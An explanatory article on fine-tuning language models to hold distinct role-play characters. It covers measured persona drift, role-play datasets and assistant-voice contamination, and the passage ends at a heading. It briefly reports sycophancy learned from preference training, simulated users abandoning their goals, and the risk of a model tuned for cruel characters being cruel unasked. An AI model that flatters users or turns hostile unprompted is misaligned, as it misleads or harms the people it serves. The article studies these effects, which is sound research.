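# Fine-tuning language models on role-play and character data to restore distinct personalities

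## What character fine-tuning is and the drift it is meant to correct

Character fine-tuning means training a language model further so that it speaks and behaves with a particular personality. The term covers two practices. In role-play fine-tuning, developers train a model on dialogues or texts in which characters speak, so that it can take on many roles on request. In character training, they change the personality the model shows when nobody has asked for a role.

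Both practices respond to the same complaint about the chat models that most people use. These models are polite, patient and eager to help, and when a user asks one to play someone stubborn, cold or hostile, the character tends to soften as the conversation goes on. This slide towards agreeing with and pleasing the other speaker is called accommodation drift. It spoils fiction and games, as well as more serious uses such as training psychiatrists, who get very little practice from a simulated patient that turns cooperative after ten exchanges.

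### From base model to assistant

Every chat model starts out as a base model, a network trained on a large body of text to predict how a passage continues. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a base model has no default personality and imitates whoever seems to have written the text it is given. This makes it awkward to use. If a user types a single question, the model may add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

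Developers usually begin the conversion with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect example conversations in which an assistant replies well and train the model to reproduce those replies token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Many then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates its own replies and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank competing replies and used the rankings to guide the RL stage.

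Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses similar judgements, but it needs no separate scoring model and does not require the model to generate any text during training. Developers gather pairs of replies to the same message, mark the better reply in each pair, and train the model to make it more likely relative to the other.

These steps produce an instruction-tuned model. Its assistant default is the helpful, courteous personality it shows when no other is requested. Early versions of that personality were thin, according to Understanding AI, and companies have since worked to give it more definite traits.

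Retraining every weight in a large model is expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, which a developer can store separately and swap in or out. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), which trained models to imitate individual users, used LoRA even though full retraining scored higher in a small comparison. It did so because each user then needed only a small set of added weights, and because full retraining on fewer than 1,000 examples per person risked overfitting, or memorising the examples.

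The alternative to training is a persona prompt, which describes a character and tells the model to play it. It usually goes in the system prompt, a block of text at the start of the conversation that the developer controls. A persona prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone can write one in a minute.

Researchers often have thousands of replies to check when testing whether a model stays in character. Most use an LLM judge, a second language model that scores or compares the first model's replies. Judges are cheap but have biases, so careful teams compare their scores with those of human raters.

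### How far characters slide

In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) measured this drift in two disagreeable characters. One persona prompt described a sarcastic consultant who is impatient and mildly mocking but gives sound advice. The other described a cold, machine-like consultant who is formal, procedural and without empathy. A third condition used no persona prompt, to record each model's default assistant behavior.

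The team had a language model write the user's half of 100 conversations, each 100 turns long, on entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. They replayed these lines to DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash under all three conditions and collected 90,000 replies. Because the user's lines stayed the same, no user objected to the sarcasm or rewarded a kinder tone.

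An LLM judge rated every reply from 1 to 7 on five qualities. Three are relevant to the sarcastic character (harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication) and two to the cold one (empathic language and human-likeness). For each user message, the researchers calculated the gap between the character's score and that of the same model's default reply. A gap of 0 means the character and the default assistant scored the same on that quality, and the largest possible gap is 6. The cold character's affective distance is the average of its two gaps.

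Both prompts worked well at first. Then the gaps narrowed:

| Character | Model | Distance from default, early turns | Distance, late turns | Fitted change, turn 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | -1.15 |
| Cold | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | -0.69 |
| Cold | GPT-4o-mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | -0.73 |
| Sarcastic | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | -2.47 |
| Sarcastic | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | -0.23 |
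| Sarcastic | GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | -2.56 |

The figure of -1.15 means that DeepSeek's cold character ended the conversation about 1.15 points closer to DeepSeek's ordinary assistant than it began. None of the three models lost the cold character completely. The sarcastic character fared worse in DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, where it lost more than half of its early distance from the ordinary assistant by the late turns, but it barely moved in Gemini. The amount of drift in one model is therefore a poor guide to the amount in another.

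The figures for the cold character also overstate how much the character changed. DeepSeek's cold replies rose by 0.82 points on each of the two qualities, but the gap closed by 1.15 points. The difference implies that the default assistant became less warm over 100 turns. By the same calculation, the assistant's change accounts for roughly 30% of the convergence in DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini and 40% in Gemini. For sarcasm in DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, nearly all of the convergence came from changes in the character.

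The judge's ratings also call for some caution. They came within 0.4 points of the human average on empathic language but were off by about 2 points on human-likeness, which makes up half of the affective distance. For each reply, the judge received sample ratings from the same stage of a conversation (early, middle or late), which could have pushed its scores toward a trend. The samples cannot fully explain the results, because the judge's ratings of Gemini's sarcasm stayed almost flat. The ratings measure the characters' manner, not whether they began to agree with the user more.

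Earlier work had found drift over much shorter stretches. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) set two copies of Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B talking to each other, each with its own system prompt. At every round they asked one copy a test question, and a short program scored the answer for adherence to that copy's prompt. If the prompt required French, for example, the program estimated how likely the answer was to be in French. Across 200 conversations, adherence fell significantly within eight rounds. The tested copy also began to follow its partner's instructions. Only some of the prompts described a character, so the result concerns instructions in general.

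*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) found that models playing a character mostly drift back towards the assistant in long dialogues. The study tested seven models as eight fictional figures over more than 100 rounds. Character fidelity, meaning how closely a model's words and actions match the character, declined throughout. Scores on a personality test moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no persona. By the final round, there were 41% fewer word patterns distinguishing replies with the persona from replies without it. Google's Gemma 3, playing the vampire Lestat, first answered a question about causing pain with an aesthete's relish, but after 102 rounds it turned the same question down in the stock phrases of a safety refusal.

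Fidelity to the character fell faster when users set tasks than when they interviewed the character about itself. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted. Newer models drift too. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports drift in simulated pupils with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), in a test that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

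### Why characters slide

The simplest explanation for drift is that the persona prompt fades from the model's attention. As a model writes each new token, it divides a fixed amount of attention among all the text before it, so the share that goes to a prompt at the top tends to shrink as the conversation grows. Li and colleagues tracked this share and found that it stayed level within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They called the explanation a hypothesis, since the measurement shows only that fading and drift occur together. When they forced the model to attend more to its prompt, it followed the prompt more closely but scored somewhat lower on general knowledge, which is modest evidence that fading contributes to drift.

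Leins and colleagues found that reinserting the full persona prompt at intervals cut the rate of drift by only 35 to 38%. This suggests that the prompt's fading influence is not the only cause of drift. However, the test was not quite fair, because the model could see each repeated copy for only one reply.

This explanation accounts less easily for the direction of the drift. A model that has lost track of its instructions to be a vampire could turn into anyone, but it usually turns into the assistant. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) reports a clear example found by accident. A software fault had been dropping the persona prompt of Paul, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, whenever a session resumed, while the conversation history stayed in place. When the study reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions broke down in some way, often with the agent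 speaking of Paul as somebody else. None of the 20 sessions that kept the prompt broke down. Even among agents that had gone back to chatting normally, 17 of 18 answered as Claude when asked who was speaking.

The second candidate cause is helpfulness training. Human raters tend to favour agreeable replies, so a model trained on their preferences learns to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews evidence that some forms of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, grow stronger after this kind of training. That habit makes it harder for a model to keep playing a character who contradicts and snubs the user.

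Several results fit this account. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), prompting models to be more agreeable changed little, while prompting them to be less agreeable had large effects. The proposed reason is that the models were already about as cooperative as they could get. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) reports low fidelity for personas people find unattractive, such as closed-minded or careless ones, and *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) describes a similar failure with villains.

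The subject of the conversation also mattered. Reani and colleagues found that the cold character lost 1.29 points of distance in conversations about mental health and 0.60 in those about entertainment, although both ran for 100 turns. A trained habit of comforting people would explain this difference, particularly when the user describes distress, but fading attention alone would not.

Comparisons between base models and their instruction-tuned versions provide less direct evidence of the same drift. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict the choices of some 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. Instruction-tuned models did worse than the base models they came from. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but in Alibaba's Qwen family it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations.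 Predicting choices in an experiment is a different task from playing a character, but the finding suggests that assistant training removes some of the human variety that role-play draws on. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) makes a similar argument about simulating users, saying that instruction-tuned models fail to reproduce users' ambiguous and resistant turns.

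A model can also drift towards the other speaker instead of towards the assistant. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that this influence was uneven when two models debated. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) shows that models with no assigned character can also drift away from the default assistant persona in conversations about therapy and philosophy.

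### What training could change

Of the two main causes, the pull of helpfulness training is the more natural target for fine-tuning. Earlier training put it in the model's weights, so further training can change it. Results from Binz and colleagues are somewhat encouraging. After further training on data from human experiments, their model Centaur predicted people's behavior better than its starting model did, even on tasks that were not in its training data. But more training does not always help. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that RL on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, can make a model less faithful to its persona.

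As a conversation grows, the prompt describing the character gets further from the text the model is generating. Fine-tuning can't prevent this, but it can make the prompt matter less, either by building the character into the weights or by training the model to stay in role late in long conversations. Whether those gains hold outside the training conditions has to be tested, and the results may differ between characters such as a gruff shopkeeper and a torturer.

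Researchers and developers have taken four broad positions on how to correct this drift. Some think models play characters badly because they have seen too few good examples, so they work on better character data. Others expect models to keep reverting to the polite assistant as long as it is the default, and want to rewrite that default. A third group doubts that copying examples is enough and would reward models for staying in character, so that a lapse lowers the reward even in the sixtieth turn. A fourth group thinks developers should leave the weights alone and rely on prompts.

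The disagreement is partly about how deeply the default assistant personality is ingrained, and whether anyone can measure fidelity to a character well enough to reward it. It is also about risk, because a model fine-tuned to play a cruel character may be cruel in conversations where nobody asked for a character, whereas a persona prompt has no effect once someone deletes it.

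## The view that better character data is enough

Supporters of the simplest of the four positions attribute drift to a shortage of good examples. They collect dialogues in which characters sound like themselves, train the model on them with SFT, and expect it to play characters better, without treating the assistant default as a separate problem.

This view is more plausible than it may sound, because a base model is trained on novels, film scripts and forum quarrels, which are full of rude, stubborn and frightened people. Assistant training made one manner of speaking the usual one, but it used far less text than the original training and probably didn't erase the others. The small average loss that Binz and colleagues measured fits this. If the other voices remain, a developer doesn't have to teach the model how a surly innkeeper sounds, and a modest number of examples should bring out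 what it has already learned.

*Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) states this view most strongly. It describes a language model as holding many characters' voices at once and producing a kind of average of them until something picks one out. The team tested the idea with a method called Ditto, in which Alibaba's Qwen-Chat models wrote their own training answers without help from a stronger model. Each model received a character's Wikipedia article and a question, and answered as that character would. Some questions lay outside what the character could know, so that the model would also learn to say it didn't know. The team then replaced the article with a very brief introduction and fine-tuned the same model to give the same answers.

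An LLM judge then read new dialogues and had to pick the character from four candidates. With the largest model, the judge's accuracy rose from 54% to 90%. But the 54% was artificially low, because the team had removed the role-play ability from the versions of Qwen-Chat it used.

Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned large models on dialogues written by small ones, and the reverse. The models learned to keep a consistent identity even from poor examples, and became more consistent than the dialogues they were trained on. But a small model's knowledge of the character improved only slightly when a much stronger model wrote its examples. This supports the claim that the voices are already in the model, but it weakens the case for spending heavily on data, since Lu and colleagues concluded that SFT data was not the main bottleneck. The result is also old, and being recognisable as a character is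 much easier than staying stubborn under pressure.

### What a model learns from one example

Suppose a novel contains a short scene in a clockmaker's shop. A customer asks whether he can collect his clock on Friday. Marta, the clockmaker, is waiting for a spring that arrives on Monday, and she answers, "No. Tuesday." A developer turns the scene into three pieces of text:

- **Profile:** Marta, 58, clockmaker. Curt, proud of her work, dislikes small talk.
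- **Context:** Her shop, late afternoon. The missing spring arrives on Monday. The customer has just asked about Friday.
- **Target reply:** No. Tuesday.

The model receives all three as one sequence. At each position in the reply, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training looks at the probability it gave to the token Marta actually used. The SFT loss is

L = −Σ log p(token | context)

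where the context is everything earlier in the sequence and the sum covers only the tokens of the target reply. The profile, the setting and the customer's question influence the probabilities but add nothing to the loss, so the model gets no training in writing them.

With invented probabilities for a polite instruction-tuned model, the sum might look like this:

| Token in the reply | Probability | −log p |
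|---|---|---|
| No | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| . | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Tuesday | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Marker that ends the reply | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The loss is 10.6, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The end marker adds as much to the loss as the blunt "No", because a polite assistant would have gone on to apologise or offer to telephone. So a large part of what the model learns about a curt character is when to end a reply.

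If Marta speaks several times in a scene, the loss covers all her lines and none of the customer's. A developer can then reuse the scene with the customer as the target.

### Where the examples come from

Role-play dialogue was scarce in December 2022, when the hobbyist group PygmalionAI began gathering it for its Pygmalion models. *PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023) describes how volunteers ran a browser script that copied their own chats from Character.AI, a website where people talk to user-created characters. Volunteers could keep their logs out of the public release. The released set is large and varied, though it leans strongly towards anime. It is also rough, because Character.AI's model wrote the characters' half of every chat and the group did not check the logs exhaustively.

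Paying people to play both parts gives more control. For *CharacterGLM*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) paired Chinese crowd workers. One worker chose a character, filled in its profile and played it, while the other played an acquaintance or an ordinary user. Inspectors marked weak passages for repair. The team also had GPT-4 write dialogues, but these read like formal written Chinese, so workers rephrased them. Later, users chatted with an early version of the model and edited its replies until they were satisfied.

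The obvious limit on this approach is cost. *PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) raises another, which is that most crowd workers are not actors and struggle to think and behave as someone else.

Novelists are better at writing characters, and their work already exists, but the dialogue is hard to extract. Zhou and colleagues found that conversations in novels often depend on context that is hard to isolate, involve several speakers and rely on gestures, so they had workers extract the dialogue by hand. *The Oscars of AI Theater* (2024) reports that an early Harry Potter dataset also needed professional annotators, who worked with language-model tools.

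By 2024, language models could do most of this work. *BEYOND DIALOGUE* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used open models to find promising passages in 123 novels and scripts, and GPT-4o to extract the dialogue and reconstruct each scene. *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) worked on a larger scale, using the text of 771 of the top 1,000 titles on a Goodreads list of best books. Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided each book into plots and conversations. For each conversation, it recorded the setting, each character's motivation, and what each character said, did and thought. It then matched nicknames to characters and wrote a profile of each character.

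The cheapest option is to have a model write all the data. In 2023, Character-LLM and RoleLLM generated their data with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while ChatHaruhi gave ChatGPT a character's background and earlier conversations and asked it to write more conversations. OpenCharacter, from 2025, trained models on characters from Persona Hub, a collection of a billion machine-generated personas. *The Oscars of AI Theater* notes that such data varies in quality and needs manual review. The data is also vulnerable to assistant-voice contamination, in which the characters pick up the tone of the assistant that wrote them.

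| Dataset | Who wrote the character's lines | Characters | Conversations | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPPA | Character.AI's model | 1,254 | 25,940 | Gosling and Dale |
| CharacterGLM, released part | Paid workers | 250 | 1,034 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Beyond Dialogue | Novelists and scriptwriters | 311 | 3,552 | Yu and colleagues |
| CoSER | Authors of well-known books | 17,966 | 29,798 | Wang and colleagues |
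| Character-LLM | GPT-3.5 | 9 | 14,300 | Wang and colleagues |
| ChatHaruhi | Original writers and ChatGPT | 32 | 54,726 | Wang and colleagues |
| RoleLLM | GPT-3.5 | 100 | 140,726 | Wang and colleagues |
| Ditto | Qwen-Chat | 3,902 | 7,086 | Lu and colleagues |

The counts are only a rough guide to size. Lu and colleagues, for instance, list 1,600 conversations for Character-LLM instead of 14,300, and a RoleLLM "conversation" is a single question and answer.

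Every dataset in the table except CoSER dates from 2022 to 2024. Most of the older datasets contain two-person exchanges with little or no setting. CoSER added scenes with several speakers and reasons for each character to be there. It also lets a character stay silent, since a message can consist of only an action or a thought.

Researchers still use CoSER. *OdysSim* (2026) pools it with chat logs, film dialogue and telephone conversations to train models that simulate people. *OSPD* (2026), which trains models to stay consistent with a persona, kept only 8,932 of CoSER's characters. It dropped about half the cast, minor figures with thin profiles, too few dialogues or very little text.

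### When the profile and the scene disagree

Dialogue from a novel may not match a character's profile, because the profile sums up the character across the whole book while a training example shows one scene. Suppose a profile describes Marta as curt, but she spends a chapter comforting a widow. Pairing that chapter with that profile trains the model to treat the profile as optional, which is close to the problem that fine-tuning is supposed to fix.

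Yu and colleagues sampled 800 scenes from the Harry Potter dataset and found that 83.2% disagreed with the character's profile in at least one respect, such as speaking style. In their own data, only 4.2% of dialogues fully matched the profile on character, style and personality. They had GPT-4o adjust the profile for each scene, deleting traits the scene didn't show and adding the emotions and relationships it did. They also created exercises in which a model explains how specific sentences reveal a character's traits.

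They trained Alibaba's Qwen2-7B on several versions of the data and measured how often its dialogues passed a threshold on five aspects of the profile. The untrained model passed 37% of the time. Training on the original profiles raised this to 38%, adjusted profiles to 45%, and adjusted profiles plus the exercises to 56%. With a second model, Mistral Nemo, training on the original profiles lowered the rate from 39% to 35%.

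Human annotators, by contrast, preferred the untrained Qwen2 model to GPT-4o in 38% of comparisons, rising to 64% after training on the original, mismatched profiles and 71% with the full method. Training on real dialogue therefore seems to have made the model sound far more human by itself, while correcting the profiles mostly helped the model follow its assigned profile. The scores for following the profile probably overstate the method's benefit, since GPT-4o wrote the exercises and then judged the models on the same five aspects. Each test conversation also lasted only five turns.

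### What CoSER gained

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two instruction-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They made one training example for each character in each conversation and computed the loss only on that character's messages. Half the examples left out the characters' thoughts, and many left out the plot summary or the other characters' profiles, so that the models would learn to handle prompts with little detail. They also added an equal amount of general assistant data to preserve the models' ordinary abilities.

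For the test, a model played every character in a scene from the last tenth of a book, for up to 20 turns. GPT-4o compared the result with the original scene and listed flaws, each with a severity from 1 to 5. Each point of severity lowered the score by 5 marks out of 100, with an allowance for longer scenes. The team averaged the scores on four aspects, including character fidelity.

| Measure | LLaMA 8B | CoSER 8B | LLaMA 70B | CoSER 70B |
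|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge score, out of 100 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 55.5 | 59.1 |
| Character fidelity, out of 100 | 40.2 | 46.9 | 43.7 | 48.8 |
| Word overlap with the book (BLEU) | 4.6 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 10.1 |
| LifeChoice accuracy | 61.1% | 69.5% | 86.5% | 93.5% |
| Human rating, out of 10 | 3.6 | 4.6 | not rated | 6.8 |

LifeChoice tests whether a model makes the decision a literary character would make. It covers 1,462 decision points from 388 novels, according to *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026).

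The gains were moderate, at about 3.5 points on the judge's scale for both model sizes. They held up on books kept out of training, at roughly 2.5 points for the small model and 3.8 for the large one. GPT-4o scored the large model at 59.1 and itself at 60.0. Human raters ranked the large model, CoSER 70B, first, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 6.2 and GPT-4o at 5.0, though each of the three raters scored only 20 scenes and those rivals are now several generations old.

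One side effect suggests that the training weakened the assistant's habits. When Wang and colleagues gave the CoSER models a personality interview, the characters often gave replies too short to score and sometimes declined to answer, so the team had to add an instruction asking for honest and detailed responses. In one scene, CoSER 70B also portrayed Cersei Lannister, the queen in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, with the suppressed anger of the original, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made her generically arrogant.

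It is less clear that the novelists' own words were responsible. Wang and colleagues compared authentic dialogue with GPT-4o's versions of the same kind of scene, and a judge scored the authentic dialogue much higher, at 85.1 against 76.2. But when they trained LLaMA 8B on 200 samples of one or the other, the models scored 55.3 and 54.7. Repeated tests of the 8B models varied by more than a point, so this experiment shows no dependable advantage for authentic data, though a larger one might.

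The team also points out that Higgs-Llama-3-70B, a model fine-tuned on synthetic dialogues, scored slightly below LLaMA 3.1 70B. But Higgs started from the earlier Llama 3, as its name indicates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

### What PersonaArena gained from 50 scenes

If the model already has the skill, a small amount of well-chosen data should have a large effect, whoever wrote it. PersonaArena is a good test of this because it uses very few examples, all generated by models.

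Shi and colleagues wanted ordinary people instead of famous characters because a model may have memorised the famous ones. They had a language model build 1,000 personas from blog posts, replacing names and other private details. A second model invented a social situation for each persona, such as a nervous dancer's visit to a barber, and ran the scene with two or three supporting characters. Three LLM judges scored each scene from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and a fourth model settled serious disagreements between them.

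For SFT, the team ranked scenes played by many models, kept the best 50, and split them into 1,228 single-step examples. For DPO, they took pairs of scenes in which two models had played the same persona and kept the 50 pairs with the widest gap in score. These yielded 665 pairs of better and worse replies.

Alibaba's Qwen3-8B improved by an average of 21.96% over its starting scores after SFT, and by 27.83% after SFT followed by DPO. The final model beat GPT-4.1 overall on PersonaArena's own test, which used personas the model hadn't seen in training.

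Those percentages should be discounted somewhat because the same scoring system chose the training examples and measured the outcome. The model may partly have learned to produce whatever these particular judges score highly. The judges' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.68 overall (1 would be perfect), but at only 0.42 for behavioral coherence, which covers whether a character's actions fit what it did earlier and is the quality most relevant to drift.

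Shi and colleagues also tried two outside tests. On PersonaGym, the average score on a five-point scale rose from 3.66 to 3.88 after SFT and 4.09 after DPO. On RoleBench, released with RoleLLM, the win rate rose from 0% to 28.6% and then 37.1%, slightly above GPT-4.1's 34.3%. Those rates match 10, 13 and 12 wins out of 35, so the sample may have been very small. PersonaGym asks one question at a time and scores each answer separately, as *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) explains, so it can't detect drift.

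Even after these discounts, a visible improvement from 50 scenes is hard to explain unless the model could already do much of what the examples showed. *ACTOR* (2026) suggests the same. It trained models on preferences between possible actions at successive points in a character's story. This raised their overall scores on CoSER's test without using any CoSER data, though the gains were uneven across the four aspects. Both results suggest that a good part of the benefit comes from showing a model which of two replies is better, which plain imitation does not do.

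### What imitation leaves out

The SFT loss depends only on the probability of the reply in the book, so it doesn't penalize a lapse into friendliness more than a harmless change of wording. The clockmaker's reply in the book is "No. Tuesday". "Not by Friday" would have suited Marta just as well, whereas "No problem, I'll rush it!" would have been completely wrong, yet the loss is the same however the model divides the remaining probability between them. Over thousands of examples a model can still learn the general pattern, and CoSER's scores indicate that it does. DPO partly corrects the weakness in the loss by pairing each preferred reply with one to avoid.

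CoSER's results show that much of what the model learned was wording. Overlap with the original text more than doubled, while the judge's average score rose by less than 7%. Wang and colleagues cite the model's reproduction of a famous line from the books as one of its successes.

Supporters of imitation can fairly reply that, in tests by Wang and colleagues, word overlap agreed with human preferences between models 75.3% of the time, compared with only 68.6% for the GPT-4o judge. Sounding like the author seems to be a decent sign of good acting, at least in a scene the author has written, but a user's new conversation has no original text to match.

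Novels also seldom state the reasoning behind a line. Marta may be curt because she is proud, because she is tired, or because this customer still owes her money, and each reason predicts a different answer if he offers to pay double. Training on the line alone doesn't show a model which reason applies. CoSER adds characters' inner thoughts, which help. With thoughts in both training and testing, the CoSER models beat LLaMA by 3.5 points at the small size and 3.6 at the large, compared with 2.4 and 2.2 without thoughts in either. But where the book gave no thoughts, Claude inferred them from context, so part of this improvement depends on an assistant model's guesses.

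The last gap is in long conversations. During SFT, the author wrote every earlier line in the context, so Marta is always perfectly in character when the model takes over. In use, the context fills up with the model's own replies, including any in which she has softened. Copying finished scenes gives the model no practice at bringing her back into character.

CoSER's conversations average 13 messages and its tests stop at 20 turns, whereas Reani and colleagues measured drift across 100 turns. We therefore can't tell from CoSER's scores whether imitation slows accommodation drift. PIPPA contains very long conversations, including one of 11,491 turns, but the model that wrote the later replies may already have been drifting.

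## How the assistant's voice gets into synthetic role-play data

In several of the datasets described above, an assistant model wrote the characters' lines. A developer who uses this data to train a model to play an unaccommodating character is therefore using lines written by a model that was trained to be accommodating. Because the SFT loss rewards the model for reproducing its training text, the model would learn the assistant's voice along with the character's lines.

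Suppose the developer has no novel about Marta the clockmaker and asks an assistant model to write the scene from her profile. The model might write, "I'm afraid Friday won't be possible. The spring comes in on Monday, so come back on Tuesday and it'll be running perfectly." Marta refuses Friday, as she should, but she also opens with an apology, gives a reason the customer didn't ask for and ends with reassurance.

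The SFT loss doesn't separate Marta's words from the habits of the model that wrote them. If her profile describes her as curt but her lines apologise and reassure, the model being trained learns to apologise and reassure when given that profile. One such line does little harm, but after several thousand the model may have learned that a curt person is someone who apologises briefly. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of role-playing agents, describes this kind of data generation as essentially distillation, in which a student model learns to role-play by copying a more advanced teacher. The student can pick up the teacher's faults along with its skill.

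*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* gives an example of the assistant's voice from a travel-planning task in which models played a customer with ten private preferences, including outdoor seating. The other speaker opened by asking how the customer was. The human customer answered, "Great, I'm alright! Thanks." A base model gave almost the same reply. The instruction-tuned model said it was good and immediately asked for recommendations with outdoor seating. The equivalent in fiction is a character who recites their own profile in the first line. On average, instruction-tuned models in the task expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people.

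### Style, conduct and the starting model

The assistant's influence can show in how a character talks, in what the character does, or in the model a developer starts from.

The assistant's style is the easiest kind of contamination to notice. The synthetic dialogue has too many sentences, and they are complete, polite and well organised. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* that real chatbot users used a median of 34 words to convey each part of a request, while assistant models playing users used 77 to 190.

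The assistant's habits can also affect how a character behaves, which matters more for stubborn or hostile characters. Marta could swear at the customer and still promise him the clock by Friday, and a check of her vocabulary would miss her compliance. Prompted models also have trouble ending conversations. *Real or Robotic?* (2024) reports that every model it tested as a simulated user tended to continue when a human might have stopped.

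The third route is through the model being fine-tuned, not the data. An instruction-tuned model already has the assistant's habits in its weights, and some of them may remain after further training on dialogue that people wrote.

### UserLM, the best-measured case

The best measurements of this effect come from models playing the human user of a chatbot. Researchers need simulated users to test their assistants, and they usually prompt another assistant to play the part. They can compare these imitations with millions of messages from real users. Users are also mildly difficult characters, often terse, vague and unwilling to explain themselves.

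Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained models called UserLM on the user's half of real conversations. They began with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs. Removing near-duplicates, including one template that appeared in 81,196 conversations, left 343,951 for training. GPT-4o wrote a general summary of what each user wanted, and the models learned to write the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far. They also learned to produce an end marker where the real user had stopped.

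The UserLM paper compared UserLM with assistants prompted to write like users by spreading information over several turns, keeping messages short and making occasional typos. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, estimated how likely it was that a human wrote each opening message. Prompted assistants averaged 0–3%, models trained on users' messages 77–81%, and real users 90%. Such detectors mostly learn to recognise assistant prose, so the scores measure the assistant's voice fairly directly.

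The role test, one of two that examined conduct, measures whether a model simulating a user stays in that role. The simulated user has asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. If the model then picks an answer, it has reverted to the assistant's role. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role in 38.85% of 2,000 trials, and UserLM-8b, the larger of the two UserLMs, did so in 93.95%.

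In the intent test, the model plays a user who asks, for example, who sang a particular song. The assistant doesn't know and suggests exploring unusual instruments instead. GPT-4o kept to its original question 70.95% of the time and UserLM-8b 94.65%. Naous and colleagues suspect that sycophancy explains the difference, and remark that a user needs "a certain stubbornness". Dropping the question resembles accommodation drift, although it happens after a single exchange.

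The most informative comparison involves Llama 3 8B, which the team tested in three forms:

| Test | GPT-4o, prompted | Llama 8B Instruct, prompted | Llama 8B Instruct, trained on user messages | UserLM-8b, trained from the base model | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of opening messages | 74.4 | 81.3 | 89.0 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Overlap with the summary's wording, % | 7.7 | 24.0 | 8.9 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
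| Ending at the right point (F1, out of 100) | 1.4 | 3.5 | 57.0 | 63.5 | not applicable |
| Detector's rating as human, % | 3.3 | 0.2 | 56.5 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Keeps the user's role, % | 38.9 | 63.3 | 95.5 | 94.0 | not tested |
| Keeps to the user's intent, % | 71.0 | 78.1 | 97.8 | 94.7 | not tested |

Training the instruction-tuned Llama on people's messages fixed most of its behavior. It kept its role and intent slightly more often than the version trained from the base model. The starting checkpoint mattered mainly for style, where the detector's rating was 24 points higher for the version trained from the base model. The training data therefore seems to have more effect on whether a model gives in, while the starting checkpoint has more effect on whether it still sounds like an assistant.

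Base models were better starting points overall, and they improved with size, while instruction-tuned models didn't. Among models trained from instruction-tuned checkpoints, the 8-billion-parameter model predicted real users' messages less well than the 1-billion-parameter one. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 27.25, compared with 18.45 for the smaller model.

Naous and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that better assistants make worse simulated users. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini at keeping its role and intent and at ending conversations, but its openings were more varied and it copied less from the summary. Also, nobody ran the role and intent tests on people. A bored person might well take up the suggestion about unusual instruments, so a score near 100% isn't necessarily the most human one.

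The study also had simulated users bring 65 programming and mathematics tasks to a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant solved 74.6% of them when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The team attributes this drop to UserLM-8b being a more realistic user, but much of it probably came from UserLM-8b leaving out necessary information. In mathematics, where the success rate fell from 85% to 46%, UserLM-8b conveyed only 76.5% of that information, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o. In programming, where both conveyed a similar share, the success rate fell only from 70% to 63%.

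### Newer models and the effect on training

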